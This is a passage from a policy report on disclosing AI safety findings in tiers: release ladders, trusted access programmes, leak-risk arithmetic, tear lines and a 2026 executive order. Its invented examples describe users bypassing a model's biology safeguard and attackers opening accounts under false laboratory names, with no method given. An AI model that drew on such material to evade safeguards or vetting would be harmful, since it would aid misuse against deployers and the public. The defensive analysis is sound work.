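Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder with four levels:

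- **L0, public:** researchers release the code, the test procedure, the overall results and, where the law permits, the data.
- **L1, public with redactions:** they release the same kinds of material but remove dangerous inputs, model weights (the trained parameters) or details of attacks, and record why.
- **L2, controlled access:** they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who repeat the tests or try to break the safeguards.
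- **L3, delayed release:** they announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or a mitigation exists.

Larkbench does not fit L2, which is for people who check research. L3 covers when to release material but does not specify who may see it before then, so a developer would need to combine it with another level. For example, a developer might disclose a weakness to vetted testers today and to everyone once it is fixed.

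Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but not how they synthesise a drug. Deployers of AI models similarly need to know what went wrong, in which version, and how often.

The more original part of the proposal deals with who decides. A committee would approve each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert in the subject, although a company's own safety team could replace the outside expert in some cases. They would have to set out:

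1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible and how severe the harm is;
3. whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it;
4. which level of the ladder applies;
5. when, or under what condition, they will look at the restriction again.

If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. A public log would name the members and list the categories of material they withheld. Anyone could appeal a decision to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in making it.

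A developer with an unfixed weakness cannot wait for a committee, but it could restrict the material immediately and hold the review within a month. The review date would also solve the problem with the Forum's 12 months, because it would require a new decision but not a release. Navaie tested whether the wider code could be used to score eight published papers consistently, and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). That agreement does not show that the ladder prevents misuse or that the committees would choose the right level.

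In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a developer can announce that a model is safe enough while withholding the evidence. For papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they propose linking how much authors may claim to how much they disclose. A claim gets full ordinary support if the evidence is public, and strong but qualified support if only a confidential panel sees it. If not even a panel can see the evidence, the claim may appear as context but cannot justify releasing a model.

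In an invented example, a paper claims that a model's training keeps it below a danger threshold, based on 2,400 secret test inputs. The panel examines the inputs and publishes a statement that the claim is adequately supported within its stated scope, with caveats. One caveat is that the automated judge disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8 percent of a 200-input sample. Another of the paper's claims rests on a public test that anyone can repeat. The paper also reports 90 days of monitoring without a rise in incidents, but this counts only as background because outsiders cannot examine the records.

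Such a review would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle. Warnings come too fast for that, but the rule about claims takes almost no effort to adopt. A developer that has repaired a filter but not shown the repair to anyone else should write to Larkbench "we have changed the filter and our own tests found no further failures", not "the problem is solved". Larkbench can then decide whether to keep its extra checks for a while.

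The 2026 proposal closest to the clearance system is the least developed. It came out of a workshop of 22 experts on estimating the risks of advanced AI, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and numerical estimates for trusted technical bodies. Some argued that the detail each organisation receives should depend on its security clearance or legal mandate. Jackson and colleagues list this as a topic for research, so nobody has yet worked out the levels.

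If a developer applied that idea strictly, Larkbench would get the least information of anyone, because it has no clearance and no legal mandate to guard against biological weapons. A ministry that never runs the model could receive a full scenario while the company whose product attackers are using received only a general one. Clearance and mandate are reasonable tests for deciding who should see how a weapon might work, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to decide who should check last month's new accounts.

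Workshop participants suggested that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well to other settings. Larkbench, for example, would gain more from learning that misuse tends to begin with a new account in a false name than from an estimate of how many such accounts will succeed.

### One warning in four versions

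Suppose the developer's testers find that people can bypass the biology safeguard on Model M. The developer has recorded a few real attempts, and a fix will be ready on 14 May. The four texts below are invented examples of what the developer could write.

The public receives nothing until the repair is in place, in line with the Forum's advice on exploitable weaknesses. It then reads:

> Our testers found that users could bypass a biology safeguard on Model M. We changed the safeguard on 14 May and found no further failures in our own tests. No outside body has checked the change yet. Customers who use the model through our service or a hosting provider's do not need to install anything.

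The trusted network, which includes other developers and government testers, receives this before the repair:

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Users can bypass the biology safeguard on at least one widely used model. The weakness is in the filter that checks answers, not in the model's own refusals. We have confirmed it in tests and have seen a small number of real attempts. If you use a separate filter for answers, we ask you to retest it. We will share further results with your safeguards team on request.

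Larkbench receives its notice through the host, also before the repair:

> This notice is TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Model M, which your product uses, may currently answer some biology questions that it should refuse. People are exploiting this by opening new accounts in the name of small laboratories and then asking about work outside their stated field. Until 14 May, please ask every new customer for proof of an institution. Please also review biology conversations in accounts opened since 1 April and report any that fit this description to the contact below. Please do not tell customers why. You may tell them, "We have introduced identity checks for all new accounts."

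The developer keeps the rest in an internal record:

> The test log is marked TLP:RED. It contains the inputs, the model's answers and the testers' assessment. Four named members of the safeguards team have access and will repeat the tests on the new filter before its release. A government evaluator may receive the log if it needs to confirm the result. The review committee will reconsider access on 14 November.

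Only the log described in the last text contains the method. The other versions contain different details, chosen for what each recipient needs. The trusted network is told which part of the safeguard failed, but not in which model, because its members need to test their own models. Larkbench is told the model's name and what the suspicious customers do, but nothing about the filter, which it cannot change. A developer that wrote one full report and shortened it for each lower tier would probably cut the signs of an attempt from Larkbench's version, although Larkbench needs them most.

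Governments use a related technique, the tear line, to separate releasable text from a secret report. The task is easier for the developer, who can write each version for its readers from the start.

### Harmless pieces that fit together

Someone who obtained both the network's version and Larkbench's would know more than either was meant to reveal. Suppose there are 20 widely used models and 15 broad kinds of weakness, which makes 300 combinations for an attacker to try. The network's version reveals the kind of weakness, which leaves 20 combinations, and Larkbench's reveals the model, which leaves 15, so an attacker with both versions would have only one left. The attacker would still have to find the method, but would know that the opportunity ends on 14 May.

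This could happen without a leak. A cloud company that trains its own models belongs to the trusted network as a developer. If it also runs Model M for customers, it also receives the notice for deployers. Both messages comply with the rules of their tiers.

The schemes do not deal with this, because they sort one item at a time. The Forum assigns a tier to each part of a report, and FIRST has senders label each message. Navaie's committee would ask who could misuse the material under review, and would catch the problem only if a member remembered the earlier releases.

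A developer can keep a register of everything it has released about each weakness, and judge each new text as if the reader already had everything in the register. In this case, it might remove the date from Larkbench's notice, or tell the network only that some safeguards need retesting. The register would be sensitive because it holds all the releases in one place, and it would not include what a government laboratory or an outside tester had released about the same weakness.

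Taken too far, this reasoning would stop every warning, because almost any fact could help an attacker when combined with others. A reasonable limit is to count only combinations that the likely recipients could assemble and that would save an attacker substantial work. For example, naming a model that everyone already suspects would save an attacker very little work.

### When the label gives away the result

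The Forum's movable items create a further leak, because the amount of detail in a report reveals roughly what the test found. If a developer names the tested model in nearly every report and then publishes one without the name, readers who know the guidance can guess why. The Forum says that some experts want more openness when a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private when a model has crossed a threshold.

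Suppose that 10 percent of tests find a serious problem, and that the developer withholds the model's name in 90 percent of those cases but in only 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 reports, the developer would withhold the name in 90 with a serious problem and 45 without one. This leak would therefore let a reader who sees a report without a name raise the estimated chance of a serious problem from 10 percent to 67 percent (90 out of 135).

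If the developer also withheld the name in half of the harmless cases, there would be 450 harmless reports without a name, and the chance that a report without a name was dangerous would fall to 90 in 540, about 17 percent. But researchers would lose the names in hundreds of harmless reports. It is often better to choose the tier before running the test, based on the subject and the worst plausible result, so that the form of the report doesn't reveal what the test found.

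Fixing the tier in advance does not help when the rules require a public notice that information is being withheld. Navaie's proposal would require a public log entry for every restriction, including the categories of material withheld. The strictest tier in Vishwarupe and colleagues' scheme also requires a public statement of the claim and the reasons for the restriction. For a finished study, the accountability justifies the disclosure. But if a bypass still works, a log entry reading "biology safeguard, details withheld until 14 May" would be an attention hazard, because it would tell attackers which safeguard is weak and suggest when it will be repaired. The developer could instead give the entry to an independent reviewer at once and publish it after the repair, or publish all its entries together every three months.

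### Explaining a restriction to users

Larkbench has begun asking customers to prove they belong to an institution, and one customer wants to know why. The notice is marked AMBER+STRICT, so Larkbench is not allowed to share the reason. It could ask for permission, as FIRST and the Singaporean agency advise, but the request would have to go through the host to the developer while the customer waits on the phone.

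The invented notice therefore includes a sentence for customers. Writing it in advance lets the developer give permission once for all deployers, and hundreds of support desks don't have to improvise. The sentence should be true. If Larkbench falsely blamed a technical fault, customers who later learned the real reason would have grounds to doubt its next explanation, and a customer who relied on the false one might have a legal complaint.

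The sentence also has to match what Larkbench does. If the company asked only small laboratories for proof, the check would reveal the sign the company was looking for, whatever the support desk said. Asking every new customer hides the sign, but it also makes some extra work for large universities that nobody suspects.

A refusal in the middle of someone's work is harder to explain than a check on new accounts. Suppose the repaired filter blocks the customer who studies a harmless plant virus. The customer needs to know that the refusal was deliberate, that it may be a mistake, and whom to ask for a review. Larkbench can explain all this without naming the weakness. But an attacker can ask for a review too, so Larkbench should decide reviews on evidence of who the customer is and what the laboratory does, and should not explain which words in the question triggered the filter.

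## Deciding whom to trust without a clearance

The notice about Model M goes to every deployer of the model, and one of them may be a front for the people the notice describes. Tiers determine which kinds of organisation may receive a piece of information, but the developer or host must still find out whether a particular company is what it claims to be, whether the person receiving the information works there, and whether that person will keep it confidential. Governments use clearances for this, but companies have to rely on weaker checks.

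### What a clearance tests and what companies test instead

Under President Clinton's 1995 order, applicants for a clearance must have a personal history that shows loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment, with no conflicting allegiances and nothing that others could use to coerce them. Investigators look into debts, criminal records and foreign contacts, and check whether the applicant told the truth about them. The outcome is a judgement of character, backed by the threat of prison, and it is sometimes wrong. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied the documents he gave to journalists in 2013.

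A developer has no right to see most of those records, and few customers would agree to have their neighbours questioned to get a software account. The developer has six main substitutes for these checks.

| Substitute | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Expose a false name, or one person applying many times | A real person with bad intentions; a borrowed account |
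| Proof of the organisation and its purpose | Expose a company that does not exist or does no work in the field | A real company with a hidden purpose; an employee acting for himself |
| Security requirements | Reduce theft, if the company really meets them | A deliberate leak; a false declaration |
| Contract and non-disclosure terms | Deter people with something to lose; give grounds for a claim later | Anyone a court cannot reach; a leak that nobody traces |
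| Logging | Reveal suspicious use of the model | What people do with a message after reading it |
| Removal for breach | Stop further access | Whatever the recipient already knows |

Identity checks are the most developed of these. OpenAI's general verification requires an original government document and, if the company asks, a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder to open many accounts under invented names, but an attacker using his own passport would pass. An identity check may also omit facts that a clearance file would contain, such as nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the company cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in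 real time.

Evidence about an organisation shows more about its purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* admits penetration testers, firms that clients pay to attack their systems and find weak points. A firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of FIRST or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, work contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks make a front company harder to set up, though not impossible, and they do little to expose a dishonest employee at a genuine firm.

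Anthropic relies on applicants' own word that they have certain security controls, which for offensive work include company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Those background checks are the closest any of these checks comes to a clearance, and the employer carries them out, not Anthropic. OpenAI also relies on declarations, but attaches penalties. The contract terms on its Albanian-language application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, are in English and make a false answer a material breach. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately and pay third parties' costs if they break the terms, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. A shell company with no assets has little reason to take these penalties seriously, though a bank would.

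Logging works only where someone can review the logs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default data retention period of 30 days for the company's most restricted models. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page limited the program on Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, to customers exempt from retention, because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

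These last substitutes work much better for model access than for warnings. A developer can monitor how a customer uses a model and switch off access, but it cannot see Larkbench's founder forward an email, and expelling Larkbench afterwards would not undo the disclosure. A developer that sends information therefore has to get more of its assurance beforehand, or send information that would do less harm if it leaked. Even for access, OpenAI's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", according to its *Request Daybreak Access*.

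### The developers' own programmes

In a trusted access programme, a developer gives vetted users capabilities or information that the public does not get. The best-known programmes deal with computer security, where owners and attackers use the same skills to find flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both have smaller programmes for biology.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Main checks | Members | What they receive |
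|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations whose software or services very many people depend on | Anthropic's security requirements | About 200 in June 2026 | A restricted model; findings and methods from other partners |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams; individuals for the lowest tier | Identity or business verification, description of work, attested controls | No figure given | Models with fewer blocks on security work |
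| Daybreak, also called Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Security teams; individuals for the lower tier | Identity, intended use, account security, legal attestations | No figure given | Fewer refusals; specialised models in the higher tier |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, among others | No figure given | A less restricted service |
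| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life sciences researchers | Vetting; no detailed criteria given | No figure given | Restricted models for research |

**Project Glasswing.** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The project's launch announcement named partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's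 *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

The warnings Glasswing circulates concern flaws in software, not ways of misusing the model. At first, confidentiality terms meant to protect members could keep even those warnings from outsiders with similar flaws. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality terms in their contracts. They worried about handing over sensitive findings and about becoming targets. About five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and advice with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and even the public, as long as they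 followed the norms of responsible disclosure.

Anthropic also offers some of the partners' tools on request to qualifying customers outside the group. These include ready-made instructions for the model and a program that maps likely targets in a company's code. The tools help with defence and are closer to what a deployer needs than the restricted model is.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 approved users each. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, with up to 25 approved users each, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing members get Specialized Access to current models without a new review. Anthropic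 aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, far quicker than a background investigation could be.

Approval covers the organisation's own security work. A member that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Larkbench's assistant would be such a product even if it dealt with computer security.

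OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a Blue access tier for ordinary defensive work and a Red tier for work such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's own test of advanced attack requests, the specialised model in the Red tier completed 95 percent, while the general model completed 1.5 percent normally and 2 percent with Blue access. The test measured how often the models complied, not the damage that could result, but the gap shows why the Red tier needs stricter vetting.

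An individual can apply only for Blue and needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes "know your customer" checks of the kind banks use. OpenAI also weighs how far the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a judgement of usefulness rather than trustworthiness. It forbids members to extend Daybreak to customers or build it into products, and directs companies that want to do either to a separate partner programme. Another tier serves approved government missions.

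On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), an American non-profit, announced a pilot with OpenAI for state, local, tribal and territorial governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Participants use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, confirm them and decide which to repair first. OpenAI's head of national security policy said the partnership aims to give smaller and under-resourced teams tools, training and support. The Center did not say how many organisations will take part. It runs an information exchange that these governments already belong to, so a county with two IT staff can deal with an organisation it knows. The pilot will also produce guidance for the wider public sector, which could help bodies that don't join.

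**Biology.** OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for researchers whose legitimate work is obstructed by the standard safeguards. Anthropic has been setting up its own program with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. A university laboratory among Larkbench's customers might qualify for one of these programs. Larkbench itself doesn't need either one, because it wants to know which requests to worry about rather than have the model answer more of them.

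In both biology and security, the benefits the two companies list are mostly access to stronger models and fewer refusals. They don't include regular warnings about how people misuse the models or details of the safeguards. A developer could still use the same vetting process to share these. If it can confirm in two days that a security team exists and does the work it describes, it could confirm the same about a twelve-person software company and add its address to a mailing list.

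### How leaks multiply with the size of the list

Suppose a developer sends a secret to n recipients and each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. One recipient keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Recipients | If each leaks with probability 0.5% | If each leaks with probability 0.05% |
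|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 92% | 22% |

The values of p are invented, because nobody has good figures for how often vetted companies leak, but the pattern holds for any small p. If p is 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one leak passes one half at 139 recipients. A developer that wants to go from 50 recipients to 500 without raising the risk must find recipients who are each a tenth as likely to leak, and the checks in the previous table are unlikely to achieve that.

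If p applies to each person who reads the message, rather than to each organisation, an organisation with 75 readers has a 31 percent chance of leaking and one with 25 readers has a 12 percent chance. This is a good reason to cap users as well as organisations. Sending more secrets raises the risk in the same way as adding recipients, because ten separate secrets sent to 50 people give as many chances of a leak as one secret sent to 500.

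In the rule for sharing or withholding, a longer list of recipients raises the reach, but it also raises the gain because more defenders can act. Each new recipient also adds less risk than the one before. The first adds half a percentage point to the chance of a leak, while the 501st adds only 0.04 percentage points, because the secret has probably leaked by then. The method should therefore go to a handful of people, few enough that it may well stay secret. The notice for deployers should contain only information whose leak the developer could accept, so that it can go to all of them.

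The formula assumes that recipients leak independently, which is often false. If 500 deployers used the same email provider and the only risk were a 0.5 percent chance of a break-in there, the chance of any leak would be 0.5 percent rather than the formula's 92 percent, but a break-in would expose all 500 copies at once.

Attackers also choose their targets, and one careless recipient can account for most of the risk. If 49 recipients each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking and one careless recipient has a 20 percent chance, the average is about 0.5 percent and the chance of at least one leak is 24 percent, close to the figure in the table. Removing the careless recipient lowers that chance to 5 percent, while stricter vetting of the other 49 could lower it only to 20 percent. The developer would therefore do better to look for the recipient most likely to leak than to raise the standard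 for everyone.

A recipient who forwards the message adds people the developer doesn't know about. As the list grows, each recipient may also feel safer leaking, and so become more likely to do it, because many others could have been the source. A developer can counter this by varying the wording slightly in each copy, so that a leak can be traced to the person who received that version.

### Microsoft's experience with vetted security firms

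Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given vetted security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's software shortly before the patches come out, so that the firms can have defences ready for their customers. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Within days, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had reported the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written for his report. Microsoft confirmed that the code appeared to match what it had given to members. In May it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, which it said had broken the agreement.

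That breach is as close to proved as such cases get, though the finding was Microsoft's own and no court tested it. Microsoft did not show publicly that the firm had meant to help attackers. The contract gave Microsoft grounds to remove the firm, but the removal came about two months after the leak. The leak was traceable partly because it contained a distinctive working method. A leaked summary in ordinary words might not have been traceable, so one confirmed case is weak evidence of how many leaks occurred.

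In the 2025 case, a leak is only suspected. That July, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. A researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released patches on 8 July. Microsoft later said it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws from 7 July, and blamed three groups based in China, two of which it described as state actors. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said that programme members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and he considered a leak from the programme the most likely explanation. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating the possibility.

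The timing fits a leak, but somebody could also have found the flaws independently or learned about them from another source after the contest. The patches were incomplete, so attackers could study them to find what remained open. That may explain much of the later wave, but not the attempts made the day before the patches came out.

Microsoft changed the rules without publicly establishing that a member had leaked information. In August 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had stopped giving demonstration code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those firms would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours.

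Most of the substitutes for a clearance fail under such a law, because a company can be genuine, keep its systems secure and intend to honour its contract, and still have to hand the information over. Anthropic similarly lists the risk of compelled access among its grounds for refusing an applicant. Microsoft responded by giving the firms less information and giving it later, which protects the secret regardless of who leaks or why. It also means that honest firms in those countries, and their customers, now get their defences later.

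### Whether company-run lists are fair

The obvious complaint about these lists is that large firms get on them first. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies, and they had months to find and repair flaws in their own products with a model that smaller rivals could not use. Firms with this access can also gain further advantages. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, a repair service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, requires customers to have access to a model such as Mythos and opened only to founding partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Members of Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, pool flaws they found through Glasswing and Daybreak and receive repaired versions of the affected software before the flaws are made public.

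For software flaws, there is a good case for favouring large firms, because they protect the most users. When Mozilla tested Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and everybody who installed that version benefited without being on an access list. Adding small companies that only use Firefox would have increased the risk of a leak without fixing any flaws. IBM has also offered a less restricted part of Lightwell free to more than 185 universities and 100 non-profit organisations and think tanks.

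The reply is weaker for misuse of AI models. Suppose ten hosts carry 90 percent of a model's use and 490 small deployers carry the rest. If each recipient has a 0.5 percent chance (p) of leaking a warning, telling only the hosts gives a 5 percent chance of a leak, and telling everyone gives 92 percent. The developer should tell only the hosts if attackers are spread evenly among users, but an attacker those hosts have learned to spot will try the other 490 deployers. Size is a reasonable test of who should get a restricted model or a working method, but a poor test of who should hear that false laboratories are opening accounts.

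Small applicants also have less chance of correcting a mistake than large customers, who can ask an account manager what happened. If an individual fails OpenAI's verification, OpenAI says its support staff can neither overrule the decision nor give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy is useful because an explanation would help an impostor prepare a better application. But the checks do go wrong. OpenAI has admitted a technical error in its verification process, withdrawn access from the individual accounts affected and told their holders to reapply. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

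In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) recommend that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the access tiers and oversee who gets into them, instead of leaving the choice to developers.

Toh and Jain point out that developers who assign tiers themselves act quickly but without independent verification. An outside body would have less reason to favour good customers or keep out competitors, though it would probably be slower, and governments that pick their own "trusted partners" have favourites too. Toh and Jain are also concerned with access to models, where admitting the wrong party can do great harm. But for a notice that the developer has written to be safe even if it leaks, a confirmed address and proof that the company deploys the model should be enough, and Larkbench could supply both in an afternoon.

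## Turning classified findings into warnings that uncleared people can use

Once Larkbench has confirmed its address, the developer can send Larkbench any notice it is free to write. But if a government laboratory discovered the weakness in Model M, or an intelligence agency learned who is exploiting it, the finding may be classified. If it is, someone in the government has to write a version that uncleared people may read.

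### How a tear line works

Intelligence services do this with a tear line. The writer of a secret report adds a shorter, safer text that officials can detach and pass on. The American rules are in ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. A tear line must give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. An invented report might look like this:

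> **SECRET.** A member of the group, who has reported accurately for three years, told us that it rents AI models through laboratory software companies, registering as newly founded research firms. A national laboratory put the group's questions to Model M, checked the answers against classified data, and found several correct. We judge with moderate confidence that the group will open more accounts before September.
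>
> *(tear here)*
>
> **UNCLASSIFIED.** A group that wants to cause mass casualties rents AI models through laboratory software companies, registering as newly founded research firms. The source is potentially credible. We judge with moderate confidence that the group will open more accounts before September.

Larkbench could act on the lower text today by checking every research firm that opened an account recently. But it would not learn that the group used Model M or that the model's answers were good.

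The warning has to keep the original confidence level. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires facts, judgments, confidence levels and the language of probability to match in both versions. An official who shortened the last sentence to "the group will open more accounts" would give Larkbench a stronger warning than the evidence supports.

A tear line can still be classified, because the 2012 directive calls for a lower classification only "when possible". A Top Secret report may therefore produce a Secret tear line, which Larkbench cannot read. Unclassified text is required only for reports of unevaluated threat information that identify particular Americans, places or targets in the United States, or methods of attack. Renting models through false research firms arguably counts as a method of attack, but a model's score on a secret test probably doesn't.

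The directive also lists eight categories of information that writers may leave out. These include the identity of a source, the details of a covert operation, and information from a foreign government that restricted its use. If a British laboratory had tested Model M and shared the result on condition that it not be passed on, American officials could omit it, even if it would help deployers.

An official can declassify a report by deciding that its information no longer needs protection. Anyone may then read it, whereas a tear line leaves the original report secret. Declassification can preserve all the evidence, but officials may not agree to it until the source is safe or the weakness is gone.

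| Step | What the reader loses | What Larkbench can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the source | Who reported it and how they knew | Judge the source's record, or notice that two warnings come from the same person |
| Removing the method | How the agency collected or tested the information | Check whether the finding applies to its own product |
| Making details vaguer to lower the classification | Names, dates, places, perhaps the model | Decide where to look first |
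| Waiting for declassification | Time | Act before the accounts open |

### Who can ask for one

An agency that wants a tear line must ask the agency that wrote the report and state the intended use and recipients. A routine request should get an answer within seven days. An urgent one, about an imminent threat to Americans or the country's critical infrastructure, should get one within 24 hours. The requester may suggest wording, but it can be used only with the originating agency's approval. If the originating agency refuses, it must explain why, and the requester can appeal to that agency's head. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence.

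Larkbench can't use any of this, because it is not an intelligence agency and won't know that the report exists. It would need an agency such as DHS's intelligence office to ask on its behalf.

The text also has to reach the people who need it. The 2012 directive makes DHS and the FBI responsible for sending tear lines about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to state, local and tribal police and other emergency responders, but not to companies. Under ODNI's 2017 directive, agencies should share analysis with private companies when law and policy allow it. Officials may therefore write to Larkbench, but no one is responsible for finding the company.

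### Judging a warning without its evidence

An ODNI directive requires agencies to label the credibility of the source in unevaluated threat reports. "Undetermined" means the agency has too little information to judge the source. "Potentially credible" means it has some basis for judging the source credible, which is a weaker claim than saying the threat is real. The directive defines no label for a source the agency distrusts. Agencies must tell recipients when their view of a source changes, so Larkbench should keep the warning and a contact address after acting on it.

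A recipient can also test a warning against its own records. Suppose Larkbench starts with odds of 1 to 16, or about 6 percent, that the group has an account with it. If a warning like this one is four times as likely to arrive when the group has an account as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 1 to 4, or 20 percent. Larkbench then searches its new accounts for research firms asking about work outside their stated field. Suppose the search would find one in 60 percent of cases if the group is there and in 5 percent if it isn't. Finding one raises the probability to 75 percent, and finding none lowers it to about 10 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

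A second warning is harder to interpret. If the host forwards one from another agency, and that agency has its own source, the probability before the search rises from 20 to 50 percent. If both agencies relied on the same informant, it stays at 20 percent. Larkbench can't tell these cases apart because the tear line removed the source. Officials could fix this without identifying anyone by adding a sentence such as "This repeats our notice of 3 June and rests on no new source".

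How sure a recipient needs to be also depends on how much work or harm the response would involve. Larkbench should reread a month of conversations even if the warning is probably wrong, because the work takes a few days and harms no one. It should ask for more assurance before closing twenty customers' accounts or switching off a feature. A useful tear line therefore specifies a particular action, so that a recipient who can't see the evidence can at least weigh the work and harm involved.

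### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, brought classified testing into the ordinary release of AI models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a process with other officials. It works in four steps:

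1. The agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

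Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly bars interpreting it as a licensing requirement. The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The Director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, that word refers to the threshold, and the order does not separately name who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the Director both decisions, and argues that outsiders could not then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff,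 check the assessments before the agencies decide.

Under the order, the agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not mention deployers or set another route for assessments to reach them. It does not define "developer", so a host or a company that adapts models might argue that it qualifies, but Larkbench would have a weak case. Larkbench couldn't sue for an assessment either, because the order creates no enforceable rights. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, not Larkbench's biology problem.

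Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. These measures could help a hospital protect its network, but the hospital would not learn from them how people might misuse the AI model in its patient portal.

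The tear line rules could fill part of this gap. The 2012 directive applies to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency, so NSA reports containing threat information should generally come with a tear line. It is unclear whether a test of a commercial model counts as an intelligence report, and the order does not settle the question.

Deployers may also have lost an unclassified source. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Until then, anyone could read them without a clearance or a place on a list.

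### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, before the agencies had built the process, the government used a different power against Anthropic. The company had just released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a smaller group.

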